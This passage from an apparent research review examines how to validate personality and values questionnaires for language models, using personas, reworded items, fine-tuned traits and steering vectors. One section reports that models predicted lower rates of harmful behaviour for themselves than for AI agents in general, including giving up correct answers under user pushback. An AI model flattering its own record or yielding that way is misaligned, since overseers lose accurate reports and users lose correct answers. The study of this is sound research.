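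To test whether recognizable wording causes the consistency, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say." The encoder's success rate fell from 78% to 43% for the values items and from 77% to 48% for the Big Five items, so the rewording only partly hid the traits.

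Consistency on the Big Five Inventory fell from 49% to 24% of variation explained, and it fell in all eight models (p = 0.004). On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, with drops in five of the eight models, and this could be chance (p = 0.078). The evidence that wording contributes to consistent answers is therefore good for the Big Five but only suggestive for values.

Even the Big Five result has another possible cause. The rewritten items describe narrower behavior, and a sociable person may be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation. People's answers might also become less consistent, which the experiment could not test because it compared only models. But rewording also brought the questionnaires' rankings closer to the rankings from generation probabilities, raising the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.46 for the Big Five and from 0.31 to 0.42 for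 values. This agreement would more likely have fallen if the new items were simply worse.

#### Personas without trait words

A model can work out the expected answers even when a persona doesn't name a trait. In one study, researchers gave seven models system prompts such as "You are 80 years old or older. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." Other prompts specified sex, education or political orientation. They then compared how each persona changed a model's values with how the same group differs from the whole sample of 37,398 European Social Survey respondents.

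| Measure | Similarity to the human pattern (1 = same direction, 0 = unrelated) | Values that moved in the human direction |
|---|---|---|
| 40-item values questionnaire | 0.60 | 62 of 80 |
| 21-item values questionnaire | 0.47 | 55 of 80 |
| Generation probabilities | −0.03 | 40 of 80 |

The personas shifted the generation probabilities about half as much as the questionnaire scores, relative to the spread of the model's usual profile. But the direction of the generation shifts matched the human pattern no better than chance. The questionnaire shifts went in roughly the right direction but were at least three times as large as the human differences. These results fit a model that can identify which value each questionnaire item concerns and predict how an 80-year-old would answer, but doesn't write as an 80-year-old would.

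This experiment used demographic descriptions, which give little information about personality. When Zhang and colleagues stated a character's traits outright, the effect did carry over to choices in everyday situations and to open questions. Generation probabilities for a fixed set of responses also measure only indirectly what a model writes freely. The results therefore show that a model can match human patterns on a questionnaire without matching them in its behavior, but they don't establish how often this happens with explicit trait descriptions.

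### What a circular test can still establish

The circularity argument mainly undermines the claim that a questionnaire measures a disposition. Testing a correction often doesn't require that claim to be true. For example, the lookup program described above can also serve as a respondent with a known response bias. Suppose it adds one point to every answer, and the questionnaire has eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items. For targets of 2, 3 and 4, the forward-keyed answers average 3, 4 and 5, and the reverse-keyed answers average 5, 4 and 3 before reverse-scoring. The raw scores are 2.6, 3.6 and 4.6, each 0.6 too high. The balanced-key correction returns 2, 3 and 4.

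This is a valid check of the scoring formula even though the program, like the simulated people of Nieto and colleagues, has no traits. A persona prompt also supplies known answers, with the advantage that the biases come from a real language model instead of the experimenter's assumptions. The check is equally valid whether the model's unbiased answers came from disposition or reading comprehension.

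Even a circular test can fail. *The Personality Trap* changed the starting answers so that every simulated person had the maximum neuroticism score of 6. When the models retook the questionnaire, the scores averaged 6.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.96 with GPT-4o, but only 4.05 with GPT-3.5 and 3.94 with Llama 3.2 3B. The same change for psychoticism gave averages from 5.51 down to 2.75. The models were given the answers almost word for word and still gave less extreme ones, perhaps because of their safety training.

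A failed test is therefore useful when the researcher compares raw and corrected scores from the same personas. If the raw scores follow the targets and the corrected scores don't, the model evidently understood the descriptions and the correction lost information. If neither follows the targets, the induction itself may have failed, as it did for the extreme personas of the smaller models. A correction that gives everyone a 3 would fail the test even though the test is circular.

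One important exception is corrections that make items less transparent or harder to fake, because these also make it harder to match an item to a description. Their scores may follow the targets less closely because reading comprehension helps less, even if they measure dispositions as well as before or better. For example, the rewritten Big Five items got less consistent answers, which would count against them by the usual standards, but their rankings agreed better with what the models were likely to write. The lower recovery that Okada and colleagues found for the paired format could have a similar cause, in addition to the information lost because of its design.

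Poor recovery is strong evidence against a correction that only rescores the same answers, but weaker evidence against one that changes the questions.

### Controls and what each rules out

Researchers can use controls to remove parts of the circularity one at a time. Each control rules out one way of getting the right answer without the trait, but none is conclusive.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
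|---|---|---|
| Personas that describe events and habits, with no trait words | The model matched a word in the description to the same word in the item | The model may infer the trait from the habits and answer accordingly |
| Items reworded to hide the trait | The model recognized the trait from the item's vocabulary | The new items may measure something narrower |
| Different models write the persona and answer as it | A model picked up on its own phrasing | Models trained on similar text may share the same ideas about how traits show |
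| Irrelevant personas, whose details have no bearing on the trait | Any character description at all would have moved the score | A relevant description may still change only the answers |
| Scoring through another channel, such as a story or a choice of actions | The model only learned which number to pick on a rating scale | The prompt may lead the model to portray the trait in that channel too |

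The first two controls work best together. A persona might include the sentence "You rang your sister from the bus and missed your stop", followed by the item about keeping a conversation going. No word links the two, so the model needs an idea of the person to connect them. This makes the target less certain, because it is unclear how talkative the sentence implies the person is. People who don't know the intended level could rate the descriptions first, and their average rating could then replace it as the target.

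Irrelevant personas give a baseline for judging the effect of trait personas. If fifty biographies about jobs and pets, with no trait statement, raise a model's neuroticism score from 2 to 3, then part of any rise under an "anxious" persona comes from playing any human character. A researcher should also check how much scores vary among the irrelevant personas, because a difference between two trait levels means little if a change of hobby, such as from gardening to stamp collecting, produces one just as large.

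#### A life story between the profile and the score

*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) combined two of these controls by using a different model for each step and having the persona tell a life story instead of answering a questionnaire. The data came from 290 people who had completed the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and nine other scales. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a persona of about 1,000 words, adding some biographical facts and a brief description of appearance. GPT-4.1 then played the persona in a 24-part life story interview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the story and filled in the 60 HEXACO items for the person in it.

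The recovered scores correlated with the people's own scores at an average of 0.750 across the six traits, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. When the scoring model read the persona itself instead of the story, the average was 0.882, so the stories kept most, but not all, of the information. Results were similar when Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the stories (0.744 and 0.740), which makes it unlikely that the scoring relied on cues shared only by one particular pair of models.

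Wigler and colleagues also tested whether the stories conveyed personality or only biographical facts. They removed all biographical details from the personas and asked other models to match each story to the right persona out of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached 95%, but the researchers suspect it had an advantage because it had also removed the biographical details. The 16-point gap suggests how much using one model for both tasks can inflate its score.

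Their check for copied questionnaire items is less reassuring. They compared each sentence in the stories with each HEXACO item and calculated the share of distinct words in the pair that appeared in both. No pair exceeded 70%. But the sentence from *The Personality Trap* about staying in the background shares only 5 of 20 distinct words (25%) with the question it echoes. The check therefore rules out near-verbatim copies but would miss an obvious paraphrase.

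This control removes the rating scale from the model that plays the character, but the persona still described each trait explicitly, with examples of behavior. Personality is also much easier to infer from the stories than from people's own writing. Wigler and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.37 to 0.53 from earlier attempts to predict questionnaire scores from real text, but caution that the figures are not directly comparable. A character that a model builds from a trait profile shows its traits consistently, while a person's life story is mostly about other things.

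Nine of ten features coded from the stories, such as warmth and vulnerability, correlated weakly (0.13 to 0.27) with the same features in the participants' real conversations. The biographical facts in the personas came from conversation transcripts in the same dataset, so some of this correlation may come from those facts rather than personality.

The study did not include a bias correction, but its design would suit testing one well. Scores from the stories could be used to check whether the personas show the intended traits, and the same personas could then answer a raw and a corrected questionnaire.

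#### Respondents with details that pull against the trait

A real person's answer to an item depends on more than the trait it measures. An extravert who already has many friends might not agree with "I like attending social events." Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, call such facts mediators and use them to find good questionnaire items. They aimed to replace some of the costly testing of new items on people.

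Each simulated respondent's description first states the trait outright, as in "I highly value conscientiousness", and defines it. It then adds a few everyday sentences from an older dialogue dataset as irrelevant detail, such as "I have a 401k". One mediator is mixed in with them, for example "I like roles that allow for flexibility and undefined duties." GPT-4.1 wrote the mediators, and GPT-4.1 mini answered as 500 different respondents.

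All 500 respondents had the same stated trait. If the model had only matched that statement to the items, they would all have given nearly the same answers, leaving nothing to analyze. The differences between respondents came from the other sentences in their persona prompts. Lim and colleagues kept the new items whose answers correlated with answers to an established questionnaire, reasoning that such items hold up despite the contrary details.

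The researchers judged the choice of items by a standard from outside the simulation. An average of about 77 people per survey answered the same items, and they calculated how well each item agreed with the established questionnaire among those people. The table gives the percentile of each chosen set among all possible sets of the same size, so random choice should average 50. The last two columns use mediators that GPT-4.1 wrote from the trait's definition, either freely or within five categories from a psychological theory.

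| Questionnaire | No mediator | Free mediators | Mediators by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five | 82.2 | 99.3 | 71.0 |
| Schwartz's basic values | 86.3 | 77.9 | 87.1 |
| Character strengths | 47.9 | 88.5 | 75.1 |

Both kinds of mediators helped greatly for character strengths. For the Big Five, the free mediators clearly helped, but the mediators by category did worse than using no mediators. For values, the free mediators did worse than using none, and the mediators by category made almost no difference. The best method differed between questionnaires, and a researcher could not have known in advance which to use. For the Big Five, replacing mediators with demographic descriptions did worse than random choice, at the 31st percentile.

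In another experiment, half of the respondents opposed the trait instead of valuing it. The results were slightly worse for the Big Five (94.1) and character strengths (83.8) and slightly better for values (89.0). A recovery test needs this range of trait levels, but the mix may make it harder to tell good items from bad ones, because every item that a model can match to the stated trait will separate the two halves.

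Mediators could make the personas in a recovery test more realistic, but they can also make each persona's true trait level uncertain. Someone who likes undefined duties might be as conscientious as others but answer one item differently, or might be less conscientious. A lower score would be an error in the first case but correct in the second. Lim and colleagues avoid this problem because they judge items by people's answers and don't need to know each simulated respondent's trait level. A recovery test would need mediators that don't change the trait itself, and human judges could help select them.

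### From personas to the default model

Persona tests would have a separate problem even without the circularity. Suppose a description really made a model more anxious, in whatever sense that is possible, and a corrected questionnaire measured the change exactly. The correction could still give wrong scores for the default model, which answers with no description.

The default model may interpret the questions differently from a model given a persona. A character who works in a bakery and has two cats can go to parties and worry about the rent, but a model with no persona has to answer "Is talkative" or "Worries a lot" as an AI system, a typical person or an ideal assistant, and the questionnaire doesn't specify which. A correction for yes-saying doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

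Response biases may also be weaker with a persona prompt than without one. When a prompt says "extremely talkative", the right answer to "Is talkative" is so clear that a mild preference for the last option hardly matters. Without a description, the same preference could determine the answer. A correction that removes the small bias in the personas' answers would then still be untested on the larger bias that appears without a persona.

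*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared four base models with versions further trained to follow instructions. On the original values questionnaire, this training raised the share of variation explained by the items' intended values from 42% to 61%, but on the reworded items the share stayed at about 45%. This suggests that default models, too, may answer partly by recognizing what an item is about, with the expected answer coming from training instead of a persona. However, the Big Five Inventory showed no consistent pattern, and four pairs of models are too few for a firm conclusion. After the training, scores for kindness-related traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the probabilities of generating matching responses rose in only seven.

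Default models may also score outside the range that the personas cover. Wigler and colleagues found that three models without a persona scored about 5 out of 5 on honesty-humility and conscientiousness and between 1.0 and 1.3 on emotionality, roughly a tendency toward fear, worry and sentimentality. When the models told a life story instead of rating themselves, their emotionality scores were 1.2 to 1.7 points higher. Few people have such profiles, so personas based on real people would rarely test a questionnaire at these extremes, and even a sound correction can fail near the ends of a scale. Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, found corrected Big Five scores near the midpoint for their 56 models. The two studies differ in models, questionnaires and scoring, so the results may not conflict, but they make it hard to say which range of personas would represent default models.

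A researcher can check part of this by applying the balanced-key formula to the default model and the personas on the same items, since the formula estimates a respondent's lean toward high or low numbers as well as its trait. If the lean is 0.1 points for the personas and 0.8 for the default model, the personas barely tested the correction for this bias, and the researcher needs personas that show more of it. Similar leans would be encouraging, but they would not show whether the personas and the default model match in socially desirable responding, because the formula counts that as trait.

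Fine-tuning or steering a model can induce a trait without a written description in the prompt, so the first premise of the circularity argument no longer holds. It is still unclear whether the altered model is a good stand-in for the default one, because the alteration is what gives it a known trait level.

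## Traits trained into the model by fine-tuning

A researcher can use fine-tuning to give a model a known tendency by training it further on decisions that express the tendency, then opening a new session that contains neither the decisions nor a description of them. For example, the researcher could make a model risk-seeking by training it on lettered choices, such as a sure $50 or a one-in-ten chance of $500, with only the letter of the gamble as the right answer. If the trained model later rates "I enjoy taking risks" as very accurate, it can't have copied that answer from the prompt, as a model playing a persona could.

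### Reporting a tendency learned from choices

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the experiment made models risk-seeking or risk-averse by fine-tuning them on examples of that behavior. The models could then describe the new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt pointed to it. Plunkett and colleagues see two possible explanations. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or the training that made it risk-seeking may also have made it describe itself that way. A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that a very small addition to a model's weights is enough to produce the effect, but that the effect is specific to a domain, so success with risk doesn't guarantee success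 with agreeableness.

A recovery test needs traits that can take more than two values. Plunkett and colleagues induced such traits by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differed on five attributes. Each character's random weight on an attribute, between −100 and +100, set how much they wanted or avoided it.

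Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for quiet and −50 for floor space, ignoring the other three attributes. With each attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a condo with 0.9 for quiet and 0.6 for space scores 0.9 × 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 42. One with 0.4 for quiet and 0.2 for space scores 22, so Macbeth picks the first. The training example contains the two condos and the choice, but not the weights. The training data has 50 such examples for each character. The weights are hard to guess from common sense, because a character is as likely to want a small condo as a large one.

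As a manipulation check, the researchers then had each trained model make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate its actual weights. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target weights with the weights estimated from the trained model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights with the trained model's reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
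| Estimated weights with the reports of the same model before training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated weights with the reports after a second round of training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first two rows separate training that failed to take hold from inaccurate self-description. A persona test usually mixes the two together. If the errors in the two rows are unrelated, GPT-4o's reports should correlate with the targets at about 0.84 × 0.54 = 0.45. Most of the loss comes from inaccurate self-description.

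In the second round of training, the researchers showed the models the true weights of half the characters and tested the models on the other half. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest such correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

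These results don't show that the models examine their own decision-making. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and Plunkett and colleagues both note that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model then retrieves. A stored fact would still be enough to check a correction, provided that it matches the trained level. A more important limit is that the preferences belong to characters. "Macbeth" in the prompt works as a label for one learned set of preference weights, so the experiment doesn't test what a model says about itself when it isn't playing a character.

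### Models that behave alike and report differently

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, which let them compare checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). They measured how well a model's choices matched the target weights (decision performance) and how well its reports matched its choices (faithfulness). Qwen3-32B learned to act on the preferences well before it could report them. An early checkpoint had a decision performance of 0.82 but a faithfulness of only 0.25. A later one reached 0.92 and 0.83, although the training data still contained only choices.

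Because the two checkpoints also behave somewhat differently, the researchers built a closer comparison. They trained small add-ons on top of each checkpoint, for one new character at a time, and kept 32 pairs in which both members had a decision performance of at least 0.9. They also selected the pairs for contrast in faithfulness, which was below 0.3 in the member built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 in the other. A questionnaire about preferences would look nearly useless in the early-checkpoint group and excellent in the other, although both groups learned their characters' preferences well.

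Models that learned to act on their trained preferences often failed to report them accurately. Qwen3 models of all five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report the trained preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had negative faithfulness, meaning that their reports tended to contradict their choices, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this. A scoring rule that reversed every answer would improve recovery in those two models but ruin it in the largest, so a correction validated on one model may be wrong for another. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, faithfulness depended on the training settings. Some runs with strong decisions reached a faithfulness of at least 0.8, while others with equally strong decisions stayed at or below 0.3.

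The difference seems to depend partly on where the model stores the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes one layer after another, the faithful checkpoint responded five to six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports were markedly more faithful than when they trained every layer. They speculate that a model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use only information available early enough.

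They also looked for a sign of faithfulness that doesn't require reading the report. For each model, they estimated which trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting, and calculated how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. The groups overlap too much to classify individual models this way, but the measure could eventually help show whether questionnaire answers and behavior have a common source.

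### Biased reporting and missing self-knowledge

A response bias distorts an answer that the trait still influences, but in the early checkpoint the learned preferences barely influence the answer. A correction computes its score from the answers, so if models with different trait levels give the same answers, any correction will give them the same score.

Suppose a researcher trains three copies of a model to neuroticism levels of 2, 3 and 4, and the copies' decisions match those levels. All three still describe themselves at 2.5, as they did before training, and lean toward agreement by 0.5. By the earlier equation for a single answer, each copy averages 3.0 on forward-keyed items and 4.0 on reverse-keyed items. With eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, every raw score is 2.8. The balanced-key correction gives 3 + (3.0 − 4.0)/2 = 2.5 for all three.

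The correction has removed the agreement bias exactly, yet the average error against the targets has grown from −0.2 to −0.5, and the slope is zero before and after. Judged by recovery alone, a perfect correction would look harmful. The remaining error comes from the model's lack of self-knowledge, which better scoring can't fix.

A model's predictions of its own behavior can be both biased and poorly correlated with what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across conditions, predicted and measured rates had an average correlation of 0.04. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models also predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". Adding 0.15 to every prediction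 would remove this flattering shift but would not change any of the correlations.

Changing the question format had a larger effect. The average correlation rose to 0.22 when the models had to choose between two situations instead of stating a rate. The models could evidently report more than they had when asked directly, and a format designed to reduce bias can help with that part of the problem. But most of the additional information was probably general knowledge about AI assistants. Even when a model could read the exact test items, its predictions about itself correlated with its behavior at 0.24, compared with 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. These correlations compare situations within a model, not trait levels between models, so they don't directly show how accurate a personality questionnaire would be.

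A researcher can try to supply the missing knowledge, as the second round of training did for Macbeth's condos. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, with narrower gains. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Whether or not such training succeeds, it changes the respondent, whereas a correction is supposed to improve the score without changing the respondent.

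Sometimes a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it in a quick answer. In a single run, Atkinson and colleagues let their Qwen3-32B checkpoints reason before answering, and faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, without the early collapse. A model that reasons first might also imagine a few choices and infer its preferences from them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) would not count that as introspection, because its definition excludes self-descriptions that a model could infer from its own earlier output. Comparing answers given with and without reasoning is still useful in a recovery test, because if reasoning makes the reports follow the trained level, the direct answers failed for some reason other than a complete lack of information.

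### Training on text that displays a trait

Personality is harder to express in multiple-choice answers than a preference about condos, so some researchers fine-tune on text instead. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) started from 846,304 Facebook posts labeled with the writers' Big Five scores. The researchers trained five text generators on the posts, one for each trait, and used them to write replies in 10,000 social scenes. This produced 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 for each trait, half showing a high level of the trait and half a low one. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these dialogues, either by imitation or by a method that also teaches the model to avoid the reply from the opposite end of the trait.

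When the trained models answered the questionnaire, their instructions still named the trait and its level, as they had during training, so a model could match the instructions to the items as it would with a persona. The instruction alone produced most of the effect. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the 70-billion-parameter model with only an instruction averaged 5.0 when told to be high on a trait and 1.6 when told to be low. After imitation training the averages were 5.0 and 1.3, and after the contrastive method 5.0 and 1.4. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that training produces more pronounced traits, especially at the low end. At the high end, scores with only an instruction were already at the top of the scale, so the test could not measure an improvement from training or an upward bias that a correction could remove.

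Dropping the instruction would not fully solve the problem. People who worry a lot tend to write sentences like "I'm so nervous about tomorrow". A model that learns to write such sentences also learns how anxious people describe themselves, which is close to learning the description "Gets nervous easily". The trait description is then in the weights instead of the prompt. A model trained on condo choices sees no such sentences during fine-tuning, so accurate reports from it are better evidence.

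The 8-billion-parameter model also shows why one questionnaire is not enough. After the contrastive training, its neuroticism scores on the Big Five Inventory were 3.5 for the high setting and 1.1 for the low one, which on their own would suggest that the induction had worked. On the 120-item IPIP-NEO, the scores were 3.8 and 3.7. The training was the same, so the difference between the two results must come from the questionnaires or the way the model answered them.

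### Training can change how a model answers

Fine-tuning rarely changes only one tendency. In *BIG5-CHAT*, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics problems fell from 59.8 to 22.1 after contrastive training with the high-neuroticism setting. Instructing the model to be highly neurotic, without training it, lowered the score to 29.1, so playing an anxious character probably explains much of the drop. But a model that loses this much ability may also interpret questionnaire items less accurately or use the rating scale differently.

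Training can have this effect even when no one intends to induce a trait. As described earlier, general training in following instructions made models answer a standard values questionnaire more consistently, but not the reworded items. Examples that always end in one letter could teach a preference for that letter, and warm, approving dialogues could teach a habit of agreeing.

Such a habit is especially troublesome if it grows with the trained level. Suppose the three copies from the earlier example still describe themselves as 2.5, but training has given them agreement biases of 0, 0.5 and 1. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, they would score 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. These scores correlate perfectly with the targets of 2, 3 and 4, although the copies' self-descriptions haven't changed. Adding reverse-keyed items and applying the balanced-key correction gives 2.5 for all three.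 The corrected scores match the self-descriptions, but the correction appears to destroy the recovery of the targets.

To detect this, a researcher could train control copies of the model on material with the same format and length but no connection to the trait. The average scores on forward and reverse items about unrelated traits would then show whether the model's tendency to agree had changed, and whether it rose with the trained level of the trait.

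### Testing a correction on models with graded levels

No published study appears to have trained models to several levels of a trait and then compared raw with corrected questionnaire scores. *FATE-5* comes closest, because it trains for a continuous range of Big Five targets. A small network converts the five target scores into 64 vectors and places them before the prompt, so the same network can be used for any trait level. The network is trained on both dialogues and questionnaire items whose correct answers are determined by the target scores. For example, a neuroticism target of 75 out of 100 becomes a 4 on a forward-keyed item and a 2 on a reverse-keyed one.

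On two questionnaires that the researchers kept out of training, scores correlated with the targets at 0.97 to 0.99 across three models. The typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points out of 100, compared with about 28.9 for always answering with the midpoint. But these models would make poor respondents for testing a correction for agreement bias. The 4 and the 2 mirror each other exactly, so the training teaches the model to answer without the bias that the correction should remove. It also teaches the model directly how to turn a target into a rating, which makes the test circular. The held-out questionnaires reduce this problem only somewhat, since one of them, the Big Five Inventory-2, is a later version of a questionnaire used in training.

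DPG, one of the comparison methods in *FATE-5*, is more informative here. It learns from the same dialogues but no questionnaire items, then adjusts a model's weights to the target profile. When two agents with different profiles talked, other language models judged which had more of the trait and were right in 63% to 70% of cases, against 50% by chance. The trait therefore showed at least weakly in conversation, but the questionnaire error was 28.5 to 30.8 points, about the same as always answering with the midpoint.

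The researchers measured that error with conversationally phrased items, so a rigid answer format can't explain it. But the format did affect how closely the scores followed the targets in Llama-3-8B, where the correlation was 0.20 with single-digit answers and 0.74 with conversational items. In Gemma-2-9B, the two formats gave nearly the same correlation, 0.45 and 0.48. In Llama-3-8B, the single-digit answers evidently missed information about the trained trait that the conversational items captured, so a correction would have had information to recover.

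A proper test would start with a trait that shows in choices, such as caution. The researcher could write five sets of training decisions, each giving a different weight to possible losses, and fine-tune several copies of the model on each set. Training several copies would help because the Gemma 4 results suggest that models that behave similarly can describe their behavior very differently. The researcher would then measure each copy's caution on new decisions and use that measurement, not the intended level, as the known answer.

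Next, the researcher would check whether each fine-tuned copy can describe its trained trait level in a format other than the questionnaire under test, such as an open question. A different format is needed because selecting copies whose raw scores follow the trained level would favor the raw scores. The researcher would then compare raw and corrected scores for the copies that pass, as with personas. For copies that fail, how well the scores recover the trained level is weak evidence about the correction, but the researcher can still use these copies to test whether it removes a deliberately introduced bias.

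Such a test would be expensive because five levels with four copies each require 20 trained models before any controls, whereas a persona test can use a single model. Small models would be cheaper to train, but in the experiments by Atkinson and colleagues they learned the preferences without being able to report them. If every copy failed the check, the correction would remain untested.

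## Traits induced by steering activations

Steering takes much less compute than fine-tuning because the researcher computes one vector per trait and then changes a single number to get a respondent with a different level of that trait. One model can be steered to 20 levels that would otherwise each need a separately trained copy. The prompt doesn't describe the trait, and removing the vector restores the default model exactly.

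### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of activations for every token. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) examined how these activations differ between high-trait and low-trait text. For each Big Five trait, they recorded the activations at the end of 5,000 high-trait and 5,000 low-trait dialogues from BIG5-CHAT. They then subtracted the low-trait average from the high-trait average and scaled the result to a length of 1.

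Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations average (4, 5) over the high dialogues and (1, 1) over the low ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the steering vector v = (0.6, 0.8). While the model answers, the researcher replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. With h = (2, 1) and α = 2, the new activations are (3.2, 2.6), and with α = −2 they are (0.8, −0.6). The later layers use the changed activations, so the output changes too.

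Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets of dialogues share but keeps every difference between them. If the extraverted dialogues contain more exclamation marks, the vector also pushes the model to use more of them.

### Why α is not a trait level

The steering strength α measures how far the vector moves the model's activations, and its effect on the trait depends on the model, the layer and the vector. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found useful strengths of about 1 to 8 when adding a vector at a few layers, and about 0.2 to 0.8 when adding it at every layer.

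Bhandari and colleagues chose the largest α that kept average fluency at 3.5 or more out of 5, which gave values from 4 to 12. The trait levels still differed between models. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire in their own words, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Steering toward high neuroticism raised Llama-3-8B's score from 1.6 to 4.0 but Ministral-8B's only from 1.0 to 2.0. Steering toward high agreeableness lowered Qwen-14B's score from 3.9 to 3.7. A researcher who gave every "high" respondent the same target score would mistake these differences for errors in the questionnaire.

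Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried many steering strengths (α) on Llama-3-8B. The model responded to each statement of the 44-item Big Five Inventory with a short sentence, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5. For the three traits they plotted, the score rose steadily with α. They left out every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50%. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and it rises when the text becomes less coherent.

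The side effects of steering are clearer when several traits change at once. Hoppe and colleagues raised extraversion from 3.50 to 4.20 and neuroticism from 2.88 to 4.1, and lowered agreeableness from 4.00 to 2.62. Perplexity rose by 46%, close to their limit. They trained each vector on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted. When they instead trained the vectors separately and added them, perplexity nearly tripled and the scores moved much less. A recovery test with full personality profiles may therefore have to exclude the most extreme trait levels.

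A trait can rise with each increase in steering strength, but by unequal amounts. Suppose strengths of 1, 2 and 3 produce true levels of 3.2, 3.9 and 4.1. If the researcher treats the strengths as evenly spaced targets, an accurate questionnaire will seem to compress the upper levels. To avoid this, the researcher can set the targets by measuring the trait another way at each strength, such as by having people rate stories the model writes. The curves from Hoppe and colleagues can't serve as targets for testing the Big Five Inventory because they come from answers to its own items.

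A similar calibration could assign a level to the default model. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prompt a model to show a trait strongly and then to avoid it, and a judge model scores both sets of responses from 0 to 100. They draw a line between the average activations of the two sets and find how far along it the model's activations lie under a neutral prompt. If the low responses score 10, the high ones score 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way from low to high, the model's trait score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. This assumes the judge's score rises evenly along the line. The method gives any model beyond an end of the line that end's score, so it can't place a default model outside the range the prompts produced.

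### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the three ways of inducing a trait, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured extraversion with a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's scores of written answers to everyday situations, and a classifier that estimated the trait from writing style.

Fine-tuning separated high from low extraversion well on the questionnaire but did worse on the situational questions and the writing. One likely reason is that the personality training data consisted of statements reflecting the presence or absence of a trait, which resemble questionnaire items. Steering at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both the situational questions and the writing, while steering at every layer damaged the questionnaire results. Among the prompts, those with examples separated high from low extraversion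 most, but their situational answers bunched at the extremes, with nearly all scoring 5 out of 5. Such respondents are of little use in a recovery test, which needs intermediate trait levels.

Their experiments on emotions show how much self-reports can depend on how the emotion is induced. The model chose its current emotion from a randomly ordered list and also wrote open-ended answers, which GPT-4o classified by emotion. GPT-4o also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

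| Method | Written answers showing the intended emotion | Intended emotion chosen from the list | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without examples | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning by imitation | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Vector at every layer | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector at every layer, stronger | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |

The first four methods produced about the same amount of emotion in the written answers, but the share of correct self-reports ranged from 1.7% to 100%. The same self-report question would therefore look excellent or worthless depending on how the researcher had induced the emotion. However, the methods also used different source texts, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gap between the two kinds of steering. Emotions are also not lasting traits.

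Steering vectors gave the smoothest control over emotional intensity. Increasing α steadily raised the intensity, while adding words such as "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt barely changed it.

### Steering a model's risk-taking

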